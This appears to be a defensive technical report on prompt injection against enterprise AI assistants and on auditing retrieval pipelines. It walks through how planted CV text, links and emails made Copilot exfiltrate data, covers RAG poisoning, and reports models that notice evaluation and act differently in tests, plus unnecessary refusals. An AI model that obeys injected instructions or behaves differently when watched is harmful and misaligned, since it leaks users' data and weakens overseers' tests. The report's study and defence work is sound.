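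David C gives the example of a system that scores job applications for recruiters. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiters' system.

In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a more serious case in Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how an email could make Copilot send out private data without the victim clicking on anything. Ravia calls the technique an "LLM scope violation" because text from an untrusted source steers the model towards data that the source has no right to see. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the details became public in June.

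The programmer Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. In this attack, planted instructions cause the model to fetch private data and put it in a web address that points to the attacker's server.

### SearchLeak and the instruction in a link

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search (CVE-2026-42824). The attacker sent an employee a link to Microsoft's own website, with an instruction where the URL normally contains a search query. If the employee clicked, Copilot treated the text as a request, searched the employee's mail, and wrote an answer that sent the result to the attacker's server. Varonis demonstrated this with the subject line of an email, where some services put login codes. The same attack could have reached anything else the employee was allowed to open, such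 as calendars, salary information and acquisition plans.

Copilot had two safeguards on outgoing data, and both failed. One made risky formatting in the answer harmless, but only once the model had finished writing, after the browser had already acted on it. The other let the browser load images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which could itself contact unapproved sites. Varonis points out that both kinds of flaw are old. The new element was that a link could supply the assistant's instructions.

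Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical. The Next Web reports a severity score of 6.5, which reflects the need for a click. The same research team had earlier used the one-click technique against the consumer version of Copilot, and Microsoft patched that flaw in January 2026. The technique still worked in enterprise search, despite its supposed extra protection. Microsoft has since fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation.

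In SearchLeak, Copilot received an attacker's text from a link as if it were the user's request. Strictly speaking, this was not indirect prompt injection, because the instruction didn't come from a retrieved document. Even a model that always put the user's instructions above those in documents would have followed it. The application made the mistake before the search or the model ran, by treating the link's text as the employee's own. It could have put the text in the search box and waited for the employee to submit it.

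### ReLeak and the instruction in an email

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. The team behind it, which also found EchoLeak and is now part of Cato Networks, used AI agents to generate malicious prompts and test them on Copilot.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker only had to send an email and wait until Copilot processed it as part of an employee's normal request. Copilot could then follow the instruction in the email, retrieve data that the employee had access to, and send it out. Microsoft has protections designed to stop such instructions, and they failed. The researchers found three ways to get the data out:

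| Outgoing route | Catalogue number | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images that Bing fetched | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Links in files that Copilot created, which a Microsoft background service opened | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Network access from the sandbox, an isolated area where Copilot runs code | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

Each route worked on its own, though the researchers didn't demonstrate all three together. Microsoft has patched all of them, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

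Microsoft's September patch probably closed one route for sending data out and left the underlying weakness in place. All three attacks depended on Copilot following instructions in an email. If the September patch had fixed that, the other two attacks should also have stopped working, but they needed separate patches in November. Both SearchLeak and ReLeak sent data out through Bing, so a route through Bing stayed open for five months after Varonis published its report.

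The table compares the boundaries in the two cases.

| Boundary | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Held. Copilot retrieved only what the victim could open. | Held. Copilot retrieved only what the victim could open. |
| Model's refusal | Failed, but the instruction appeared to come from the user. | Failed. The model obeyed an outsider's email, and Microsoft's protections against such instructions didn't stop it. |
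| Outgoing channel | Failed. The clean-up ran too late, and an approved site passed the data on. | Failed by three separate routes. |

An audit of Copilot's permissions would have found nothing wrong in either the ReLeak or the SearchLeak attack. Better training might have stopped ReLeak but would have done little against SearchLeak. Only a secure outgoing channel would have stopped the theft in both.

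### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to make models weigh instructions by their source, an approach OpenAI calls an instruction hierarchy. The operator's rules come first and the user's requests second. Text from documents, web pages and emails has no authority of its own, so the model should treat it as information. To teach this, a developer can train the model on examples in which an instruction in a document conflicts with the user's request, and reward it for doing what the user asked. In the human resources manager's case, the model should summarise the outsider's email without searching for the personnel file, and perhaps mention that the email contains a suspicious instruction.

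The application can help by marking which parts of the context are documents. David C cites Microsoft's finding that such marking makes attacks harder.

Models have become much better at this. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives results that OpenAI reported in October 2026. GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection, where the attacker addresses the model itself, and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. A failure rate of 2.87% is about one in 35. If every attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 24 different emails would have about an even chance that at least one worked:

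1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50

Real attempts are not independent, and test attacks may be weaker or stronger than the ones a company faces. But the calculation shows why a nearly perfect score isn't enough for a mailbox that accepts messages from anyone.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanied the model in June 2026, says that it had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) takes a more specific figure from the card. Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so it matters what the percentage counts. If 0.41% is the success rate of a single attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is

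1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56

If the percentage is the success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 attempts against Opus 4.8 would have about a 0.99 probability of succeeding at least once, so a fivefold improvement per attempt would still leave a persistent attacker with better than even odds. If the percentage instead counts scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer. Either way, the figure is for coding and may not carry over to an assistant that reads email.

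*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again, but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at questioning claims of authorisation it could not verify. That weakness could matter in a mailbox, where an outsider can easily claim to be writing on behalf of a director.

Fixed tests may no longer be hard enough to measure further progress. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models score close to the maximum on the common ones. The company therefore trained a model to attack other models, using self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses this model to find weaknesses in new models before releasing them widely. Attackers can automate their search too, as Cato's researchers did. If they practise on their own Copilot account, their failed attempts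 never appear in the victim's logs.

Another problem with ranking by source is that users often want the assistant to act on a document. The manager might ask it to deal with the requests in this morning's email. One colleague wants a meeting moved, another wants last year's holiday figures, and an outsider wants a copy of the redundancy plan. The manager outranks the senders but has told the assistant to act on their requests, so the model has to judge which ones the manager would approve. The source alone doesn't settle that, because a colleague's account may have been hacked and an outsider may be a customer with a reasonable question.

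### Restricting what can leave

The system-side answer is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a stranger and limit the damage. If the stages of the attack on the human resources manager are written as probabilities, the chance of a leak is

P(leak) = P(email retrieved) × P(instruction obeyed | retrieved) × P(data gets out | obeyed)

Training reduces the second factor, but nobody can show that it is zero for every possible email. An ordinary program can make the third factor zero by blocking every outgoing route. A permission filter gives the same kind of guarantee at retrieval.

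David C recommends putting more effort into such fixed limits on actions than into keeping malicious text away from the model. For each tool an assistant can use, a company should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to it. Filters that look for known attack phrases are a poor substitute for these limits, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

The hard part is finding all the routes by which data can leave. An approval step in front of the email tool would not have stopped any of the attacks on Copilot, because none of them used that tool. In ReLeak, one route ran through a service that automatically opened links in newly created files. To close it, an engineer would have had to know that the service existed and could contact outside servers. Each new feature can add another route, which the Cato researchers blame for the return of an old problem.

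Based on SearchLeak, Varonis advises companies to treat the model's output as untrusted from the first word and to clean it before the browser displays any of it. It also recommends checking every approved site for services that will contact other addresses on request, because one such service can let requests reach addresses that aren't on the approved list.

A company can also restrict what the assistant may do after it has read an outsider's text. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Let P(x) be everything that person x may read or do. If user u's context contains text by authors w₁ to wₙ, a cautious version of the rule gives the assistant the rights

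P(u) ∩ P(w₁) ∩ … ∩ P(wₙ)

Once the outsider's email is in the context, the assistant can do only what the manager and the outsider are both allowed to do. It can still summarise the email for the manager, but it can't open the personnel file. The rule resembles information-flow control, except that it depends on who wrote the text instead of who may read it.

This rule would have prevented the second search in the example, but it would also prevent a lot of useful work. A salesperson might want the assistant to answer a customer's email using the internal price list, which the customer may not read. Under the rule, the salesperson would have to look up the price themselves. The rule also depends on a correct record of who wrote each text. In SearchLeak, the application recorded the attacker's words as the employee's, so the rule would have given them the employee's full rights.

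Requiring a person's approval is less restrictive. The assistant could draft the reply to the customer and wait for the salesperson to check it before sending. But nobody can approve every image that a browser loads, so a company needs fixed rules for channels that can send data out in the background.

### Disobedient model or unsafe design?

Infosecurity Magazine attributes ReLeak to Copilot's failure to reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, which makes it sound like a fault in the model. A year and a half earlier, the magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* had said that EchoLeak, which began in the same way, exploited design flaws typical of retrieval-based assistants. The researchers' findings support both descriptions.

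Willison thinks the design is at fault. A system is open to this kind of theft whenever it has all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. A company assistant that searches files and mail has the first two by design, so the company usually has to remove the assistant's ability to send data out.

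David C, writing for the NCSC, argues that language models lack the separation between commands and data that can protect databases from SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, and a badly written program pastes it into a database command, so the database runs part of the text. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate, so the database can't run the data as a command, whatever it contains. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether the developer, the user or a stranger wrote it. Training and marking add a distinction between instructions and data that this underlying mechanism lacks.

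David C calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and expects that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. David C advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, distrust any product that claims to stop them, and consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection led to about a decade of break-ins before better defaults made it rare, and David C warns that the same could happen with prompt injection if companies add models to most of their applications.

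The argument shows that model training can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that the failure rate has to stay high. OpenAI and Anthropic treat resistance to injection as something they can measure and improve, and their results since David C wrote suggest that they are right. ReLeak is weak evidence against them, because it proves that some emails worked against Copilot but doesn't show how many the researchers' agents had to try or how the newest models would have responded. The NCSC and the developers can both be right, because a model may resist nearly every attack and still be unsafe as the only barrier between a stranger and the personnel file.

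The case for better models is strongest when an attack can succeed without sending data out of the company. For example, an outsider's email could make the assistant tell the human resources manager that a candidate has withdrawn, or leave an urgent complaint out of the week's summary. Restrictions on outgoing channels can't stop these attacks, so the main defense is the model's resistance to the email's instructions. The user can add protection by checking the original messages before acting.

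The evidence suggests treating theft as a design failure. Both SearchLeak and ReLeak needed an open route for sending data out, but only ReLeak needed a model that obeyed a document. Microsoft also seems to have stopped ReLeak by closing such routes one at a time. A company that buys its assistant can't retrain the model, but it may be able to turn off features that contact outside servers, or prevent the assistant from searching outsiders' mail and the most sensitive files together. Separating those searches would make the assistant less useful to the human resources manager, who deals with both every day.

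The attacker in David C's recruitment system wants only a favourable score, so protecting private data or blocking outbound channels would not stop the attack. A recruiter who reads the recommended CVs before inviting anyone may well catch the applicant who planted the instruction, but probably won't notice the better applicant whom the model ranked lower as a result.

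## How the retrieval layer is audited

An auditor who examines only the retrieval layer can establish which text the system releases to whom, and can do most of this work with the language model switched off. But this won't show whether the assistant obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

Each test has a right answer, which depends on whether the sales employee is allowed to read the personnel file. A program can compare that permission with what the search returned, so nobody has to interpret an answer or repeat the same question many times to see how often the answer is wrong, as they would with a model. Queries also take little compute without the model, so the auditor can repeat thousands of them after every change to the software.

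Leaving the model on during the test can hide a failure of the filter. If the search returns the redundancy plan but the model's answer leaves it out, a tester who reads only the answers will conclude that the filter worked.

The auditor should record the chunks at the last point before the model would receive them. Testing only the database would miss anything the application adds later, such as results from an unchecked graph search.

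### Comparing results with permissions

The basic access test checks the condition R(q,u) ⊆ A(u) for chosen users and questions. It needs test accounts with different rights, including awkward cases such as someone who changed department last week or has two roles. The best questions are ones that closely match restricted documents, since a question about the travel policy hardly tests the filter. The auditor runs each question from each account and records which documents the system retrieves. A program then looks up the user's rights in the system the documents came from and lists

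R(q,u) \ A(u)

which is the set of documents retrieved without permission. It should always be empty.

Suppose an index contains a wiki page about the northern office, a price list, the personnel file and the minutes of a directors' meeting. Three people ask whether anything will change in the sales team next year.

| User | May read, according to the source system | Retrieved | Retrieved without permission |
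|---|---|---|---|
| Sales employee | Wiki page, price list | Wiki page, personnel file | Personnel file |
| Human resources manager | Wiki page, personnel file | Wiki page, personnel file | None |
| Director | All four | Wiki page, personnel file, minutes | None |

The sales employee and the human resources manager got the same documents, but only the sales employee's results contain a violation. The sales employee moved from human resources last week, and the assistant's copy of the permissions has not been updated since. An auditor who checked the results against that copy would have found no violation, because the filter followed it exactly.

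This test covers only the questions asked. If the system filters by document, the auditor can check more thoroughly by testing the filter without any questions. For each user, a program applies the filter to every document in the index and compares the set it admits, F(u), with A(u). For 2,000 employees and 50,000 documents, that is 100 million comparisons, which a computer can handle. If F(u) ⊆ A(u) for every user, no question, however worded, can get a forbidden document through that filter. The auditor still has to run real questions, because some searches may bypass the filter.

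Neither version catches restricted content that has moved into a permitted document, such as the summary of the personnel file in the open folder.

### Planting marked documents

To look for such copies, the auditor can write a harmless document containing an invented phrase, such as a fictitious project name, and store it where only one role may read it. *Vector & Embedding Weaknesses*, a testing guide on a personal website, recommends adding a marked document as one tenant, searching for it as another, and checking whether the retrieval logs would show the access.

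In the example company, the auditor could put a memo about the fictitious project in a human resources folder and search for the project's name from a sales account. The same search from a human resources account should find the memo. If it doesn't, ingestion probably skipped the file, and the memo's absence from the sales account's results doesn't show that the access controls work.

Because the phrase is unique, a program can search for it wherever copied text might end up. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, warns that embeddings, prompt logs and caches can all expose their source data. The auditor might ask a director to summarise the memo with the assistant and save the summary. If a search from the sales account then returns the project's name, the permission check doesn't cover every route to the memo's contents.

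A marked document tests only its own folder and the routes someone tries. It can't reveal a mislabelled personnel file in another folder, and a search for the invented name will miss a summary that leaves it out.

### Revoking rights and removing labels

An audit should also measure how long a document stays retrievable after a user loses access to it. The auditor gives a test account access to a marked document, confirms that the account can retrieve it, and then revokes that access in the source system. A program repeats the search every 30 seconds and records when the document stops appearing.

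A single measurement can mislead. Suppose the assistant copies permissions from the source system once an hour. A right removed just before the copy lasts a few more seconds, while one removed just afterwards lasts almost an hour. If the auditor revokes rights at n random moments, the longest delay will on average be

60 · n / (n + 1) minutes

which is 30 minutes for one test and 54 for nine. The longest delay matters most, because a dismissed employee may need only one search.

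The auditor should test each way of losing access separately, because the changes may reach the index by different routes. The company might take someone off a document's access list, remove them from a group, move the document to another folder or close the account. The auditor should also continue an old conversation after the revocation, because a chunk retrieved earlier may still be in its history. The model would then receive that chunk again even though the search no longer returns it.

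To test whether the check fails open or closed, the auditor deletes the labels of a few chunks in a copy of the index and repeats the searches. The auditor should also disconnect the permission service, because a badly written program might skip the check when it gets no reply. These tests don't find wrong labels.

### Replaying logged decisions

To check how the system handled real questions, the auditor needs a log of who asked each question, when they asked it, which documents the search considered and the decision on each document. In its 2025 entry on vectors and embeddings, OWASP recommends detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

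A separate program rechecks each logged decision by recomputing it from the permissions that applied at the time. Suppose the system released the personnel file to the sales employee at 10:15 on Tuesday. This was a violation if the employee had lost access on Monday, but not if they lost it on Wednesday, although a check against today's permissions would flag both cases. The company therefore has to keep a history of its permissions as well as the log.

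Engineers can use the same log to test a new version of the filter before they install it. They can run last month's questions through the new version and examine every decision that changes.

Replay can't detect a search that skips both the permission check and the log. To find one, the auditor needs a separate record of the chunks in each context. Any chunk without a matching decision in the log entered the context without going through the logged permission check.

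### Comparing the index with its sources

An auditor can check that every chunk matches an approved source by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly gives a different one. A program extracts and splits the original documents again, hashes each chunk and compares the result with the hash of the corresponding chunk in the index.

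An indexed chunk with no matching source passage may have been planted or left over from a deleted document. If a source passage has no chunk, ingestion missed it. If a chunk differs from its source passage, someone may have altered the index, or the document may have changed since the last synchronisation. The audit program has to use the same extraction software and chunk size as ingestion, or many of the hashes will differ even when the text has not changed.

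The auditor needs to check the embeddings as well as the text. An attacker with access to the database could replace a wiki page's embedding without changing its words, so that the search returned the page for every question about redundancies. The hash of the text would still match. The auditor can detect the change by recalculating the embedding and comparing it with the stored one, allowing for small rounding differences. Labels also need to be compared with the source permissions.

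A matching hash shows only that the index copied its source correctly, including anything hidden in it. OWASP therefore recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden text. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes a harder case called *False RAG Entry Injection*. An attacker places text inside an ordinary document so that the model mistakes it for a separate retrieved document. Only the ordinary document has an entry in the index, so monitoring tools can miss the false one, and nobody can delete it separately.

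### Tracing authors and their mistakes

For each chunk, the company should record who wrote that version of the source, when they wrote it and which program added it to the index. For the false wiki announcement, this record would identify the account that edited the page. The record is less helpful if an intruder used the account, or if it includes only the service account that copied the whole wiki.

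The most serious gap is that these tests don't detect a false document from an approved author. Suppose the head of sales, who is responsible for the team's wiki page, falsely writes, by mistake or on purpose, that the team will close in March. The hash matches, the author had the right to edit the page, and all staff may read it, so the page passes every test described so far even though an answer based on it would be false.

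None of these tests checks whether the claim is true. Often a program couldn't check, because the relevant facts, such as a plan the directors haven't announced, may not be written down anywhere. A company can require a second person to approve the pages its assistant relies on, and ask the page owners to confirm regularly that the pages are still correct. This will catch some mistakes, though the second person may believe the same falsehood.

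### Confirming deletion

A document that no longer appears in search results may still exist elsewhere. To test deletion, the auditor deletes a marked document at its source and then looks for its text, identifiers and embeddings in the index files, caches, saved summaries, knowledge graph and logs. Embeddings can stay in the index files even after they are marked as deleted.

Backups need a separate test because companies usually keep them unchanged for a fixed period. The auditor can restore one on a test machine and check that the system deletes any previously deleted documents again before anyone can search for them. Even a thorough test will miss copies in places nobody thought to list, such as an employee's laptop.

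### Tracing a bad answer to its documents

When someone reports a false answer and the company has recorded the retrieved chunks, the auditor can read them, find the ones that contain the false claim and look up their authors. Without that record, the auditor has to ask the question again, and the index may have changed in the meantime.

An auditor has to run the model to prove that it took the claim from a chunk, since finding the claim there isn't enough. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRACE, which calculates how strongly each token in the retrieved documents influences the model's output. In one setting, it looks for influential phrases that recur in at least four of the five retrieved documents. It then repeats the calculation for each phrase and raises an alarm if influential tokens recur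 in at least three documents.

With this setting, TRACE detected about 88% of poisoned document sets and raised false alarms for about 13% of clean ones. On 17 questions where at least three genuine documents supported the same correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. A company's documents would often agree like this, for example when several pages repeat the same travel allowance. TRACE would also probably miss a single false wiki page, because it looks for repetition. The researchers tested it on attacks with five planted documents per question.

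Chen and colleagues compared it with RAGForensics, an earlier method that starts with an answer someone already doubts and uses a language model to look for the documents responsible. Their own version of RAGForensics detected 85–99% of the attacks, depending on the model and the questions, and took 5–17 seconds per question.

### Accounts that share what they learn

The access tests above examine one account at a time, but people can pool results from several accounts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) studies users who do this to find out whether a shared index contains a particular document. To hide whether the document is there, the service adds random noise to the documents' relevance scores before it selects the best matches.

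Privacy loss measures how much the results can still reveal. Let D and D′ be two indexes that differ in one document. The service has a privacy loss of ε if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[results from D are in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[results from D′ are in S] + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance, such as one in a million. If ε and δ are both zero, the results reveal nothing about the document. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that the index contains a redundancy plan. Ignoring δ, a privacy loss of 1 means that the search results can justify raising this to at most about 73%. With a loss of 3, the limit is about 95%.

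When k accounts ask the same question, each gets results with different noise. Averaging what they learn reduces the noise by a factor of √k, and Burnat shows that the joint privacy loss grows at the same rate:

ε(joint) ≈ √k · ε(account)

Nine accounts with a privacy loss of 1 each therefore have a joint loss of about 3, which is more than the guarantee of 1 for each account but less than the sum of 9. To keep the joint loss at about 1, the service would have to limit each account to about a third. Burnat's contribution is to apply this well-known mathematics to RAG and design an audit around it.

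In a simulation that gave the attacker the noisy scores, which ordinary users don't receive, AUROC rose from 0.531 with one account to 0.638 with twenty, at a loss of 4 per account (0.5 is chance). In a test with a million passages, an attacker who could see only the top five results did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.539 using twenty accounts, even at a loss of 16 per account.

That low figure is probably due in large part to the amount of noise. By Burnat's formula, the noise in the million-passage test had a standard deviation of about 29, while the original scores range from −1 to 1. For an account with a loss of 1 and 10,000 questions, the standard deviation would be in the thousands. A search with so much noise would return documents almost at random. An assistant that gives useful answers is therefore unlikely to have this protection, and Burnat doesn't claim that commercial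 services generally promise it.

#### Burnat's audit protocol

The protocol lets an outside auditor check the guarantee without seeing the documents. Before the audit period, the provider publishes cryptographic commitments to its embedding model, indexes, noise source and privacy settings. A commitment hides the data but makes any later change detectable. The provider also declares the largest number of colluding accounts that the guarantee covers.

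For each question asked during the period, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof shows that the search used the committed model and index, added the noise before selecting results, and stayed within the user's tenant. The provider adds the proof to a public ledger and gives the user a signed receipt.

When the period ends, the provider runs an agreed program that looks for groups of accounts with similar questions, and proves that it ran the program correctly. The auditor then checks the proofs and compares users' receipts with the ledger to find missing entries. If the proofs are valid, no entries are missing, and no group exceeds the declared limit, the service passes with a stated joint privacy loss.

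The guarantee fails if more accounts collude than the provider's declared limit. The provider chooses this limit, so it can make the stated loss look smaller by choosing a low one. In a small simulation, the program found every group of accounts that asked identical or similar questions, but accounts can avoid detection by varying their questions enough.

Burnat estimates that each proof would take about 9 seconds to produce for an index of 100,000 documents, but has not measured this in a working service. The auditor can save time by checking a random sample. If 1% of the records break the rules, a sample of 1,400 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing them all (0.99¹⁴⁰⁰), and checking it would take about 11 seconds. The sample would probably miss a single bad record. Sampling doesn't save the provider time, because the provider still has to produce a proof for every question.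 For 10,000 questions, that would take about 24 hours of computing.

Burnat's claim covers only the retrieval channel. After the search, the model receives the text of the selected documents and may quote it in full. The stated privacy loss excludes anything the model reveals this way.

### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST ask for

In its 2025 entry, OWASP recommends permission-aware databases, strict separation between groups of users, trusted sources and regular integrity audits, but doesn't explain how to test any of them. The entry moved from eighth place to ninth in the August 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026), with its scope unchanged, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A vote among practitioners determined three quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases determined the rest. The lower rank is weak evidence that retrieval failures are rare,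 because a company that discovers a mislabelled personnel file has little reason to report it to such a database.

According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP warns in the new edition that one customer may be able to infer information about another's documents even with authentication controls in place. Comparing document identifiers would not reveal this, so the auditor also has to check whether adding a restricted document changes the scores or the number of results.

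MITRE's ATLAS describes attacks that an auditor can turn into test cases. *RAG Poisoning* covers manipulated documents in places the system indexes, and *Retrieval Content Crafting* notes that attackers can add these documents through ordinary ingestion. *RAG Databases* covers prompting an assistant to retrieve internal documents. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, but its pages for these three attacks don't yet list the files, databases or other digital objects involved.

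NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. It is doing this through overlays, which select controls and adjust them for a particular kind of system, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. Abaya writes on a company blog that the proposed overlay for language-model assistants includes RAG. But in October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that screen loan applications. NIST renamed the project after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.

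Until NIST publishes the assistant overlay, auditors can apply the general controls themselves. *Execution & Tools / Vector DB*, an anonymous reference site, maps control AU-2 to logging vector searches and SI-7 to detecting malicious additions to the index. This mapping is a reasonable starting point, but the company still has to choose which users, questions and documents to test.

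## How model behaviour and the whole pipeline are audited

Unlike a permission filter, a model can withhold a secret in one answer and reveal it in the next, so the auditor has to give the model the same material many times and count how often it does something it shouldn't.

### Giving the model a chosen context

In a fixed-context test, the auditor bypasses the search and writes the context by hand, so the model receives the dangerous text every time. Suppose the search returns an outsider's planted email for 2% of requests for a summary, and the model obeys it half the time. The auditor would see about three failures in 300 tests of the whole assistant, and about 150 in 300 fixed-context tests. The fixed-context test is therefore a far better measure of the model, but it doesn't show how often the email would reach the model in practice.

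The auditor can choose a context that contains a secret, a falsehood or an instruction. To test how the model handles a secret, the auditor might give it an invented personnel file, the operator's rule against naming affected staff, and the human resources manager's request for a note to the sales department. The model fails if any draft identifies one of the invented people. To test how it handles a falsehood, the auditor can use the false wiki page about the sales team, first alone and then beside a genuine document that contradicts it. To test how it handles an instruction, the auditor can include an outsider's email asking for a file and give the model a dummy tool that records any attempt to send the file but sends nothing.

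Auditors need to run each case repeatedly, vary its wording and test it in conversations of several turns. Liu and colleagues' attacker, for example, got little from one question but far more from three.

The auditor also has to decide how to recognise a failure. A program that looks for the exact secret needs few resources but misses paraphrases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, exact matching caught only 51.8% of the answers that human readers judged to have revealed protected content.

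### A published test with altered passages

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested how a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, handles falsehoods in its context. The system retrieved three passages for each question, mostly about well-known facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. A program changed names or numbers in the passages, or inserted a "not", before the model received them. The table shows the results by number of altered passages. The second column counts only questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages.

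| Passages altered | Correct answer lost | False detail repeated | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

With all three passages altered, the model usually declined to answer instead of repeating the falsehood. An audit that reported only the 72.0% figure would overstate how easily the altered passages misled the model. Counting every refusal as a success would also be wrong, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated a false detail also said the context was insufficient.

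The experiment also shows why an auditor should save the exact text the model received. In an earlier version, a rounding error always put one altered passage in the supposedly clean condition. In the corrected version, the program changed a number in all three passages in only 6% of the cases where Fasolino asked it to, because most passages had no suitable number. The results in the table therefore count the changes the program actually made. They come from only 37 different questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 72.0% runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

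*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) creates false passages by having a language model write plausible explanations that contradict the right answer. These passages are probably closer to what a human liar would write than passages made by swapping a name, but the auditor has less control over what changes.

### Why the result is a rate

A model's answers vary even with the same context. When Fasolino ran identical prompts twice at a low-randomness setting, the two answers matched word for word in 88.4% of cases. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse again, and even a long series of refusals does not rule out a later failure.

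Suppose the model fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 300 · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

For n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the company's staff make 100,000 comparable requests, a perfect score in 300 trials still allows up to 1,000 failures. The true number may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. The auditor would need 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 10 failures in 100,000 requests. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

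The 3/n shortcut slightly overstates the upper bound for small samples. Liu and colleagues found that none of 15 papers on copyright and ownership mainly measured copying in answers. They give an exact upper bound of 18.1% on the share of papers that do, while 3/n gives 20%.

A weak scoring method also raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If the scoring program catches only 51.8% of failures and detects none in 300 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1.9%, almost twice the bound for a program that catches every failure. Published results often give no range. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on defences and had serious concerns about 72 of them because they reported single figures without confidence intervals, variation between runs or statistical tests.

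Repeating a question also can't replace asking different ones. Suppose the model reveals the redundancies for one wording in 50. An auditor who tries 30 random wordings has about a 55% chance of missing all the dangerous ones (0.98³⁰), and running each wording ten times doesn't lower that chance. The 300 runs would be independent evidence about those 30 wordings, but not about the wordings employees will use next month.

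### Attackers, refusals and updates

The 3/n bound assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by using each reply to choose a better request, so the second attempt depends on the first and is not a random draw from the auditor's list.

One remedy is to count whole attacks instead of questions. The auditor could run an attacking program 300 times, each time with a fresh secret and up to 20 turns. If it never succeeds, the 1% bound applies to a complete attack by that program. A cleverer attacker may still do better, so it matters who designs the attack. Liu and colleagues raised some concern about independence for 109 of the 118 papers, because developers almost always tested their own defences against attacks they had implemented themselves.

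Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The resulting bias can make a model look worse as well as better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in a safety test than in roughly comparable real use.

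Auditors have to count unnecessary refusals as well as leaks, because a model that refuses everything never leaks. When Fasolino's model received three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly without any documents. It was following an instruction to use only the context, which is sensible in many companies, but these refusals are not evidence that it can distinguish secrets from harmless facts.

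To test whether a model withholds only what it should, the auditor can pair each forbidden request with a permitted one that uses the same context. For example, a human resources manager might first ask for a note to the sales department, then for a private count of the affected posts. A good model would leave the names out of the note and give the manager the count. If the model wrongly refused 15 of 300 permitted requests, its error rate would be 5%, or 5,000 wrong refusals per 100,000 permitted requests.

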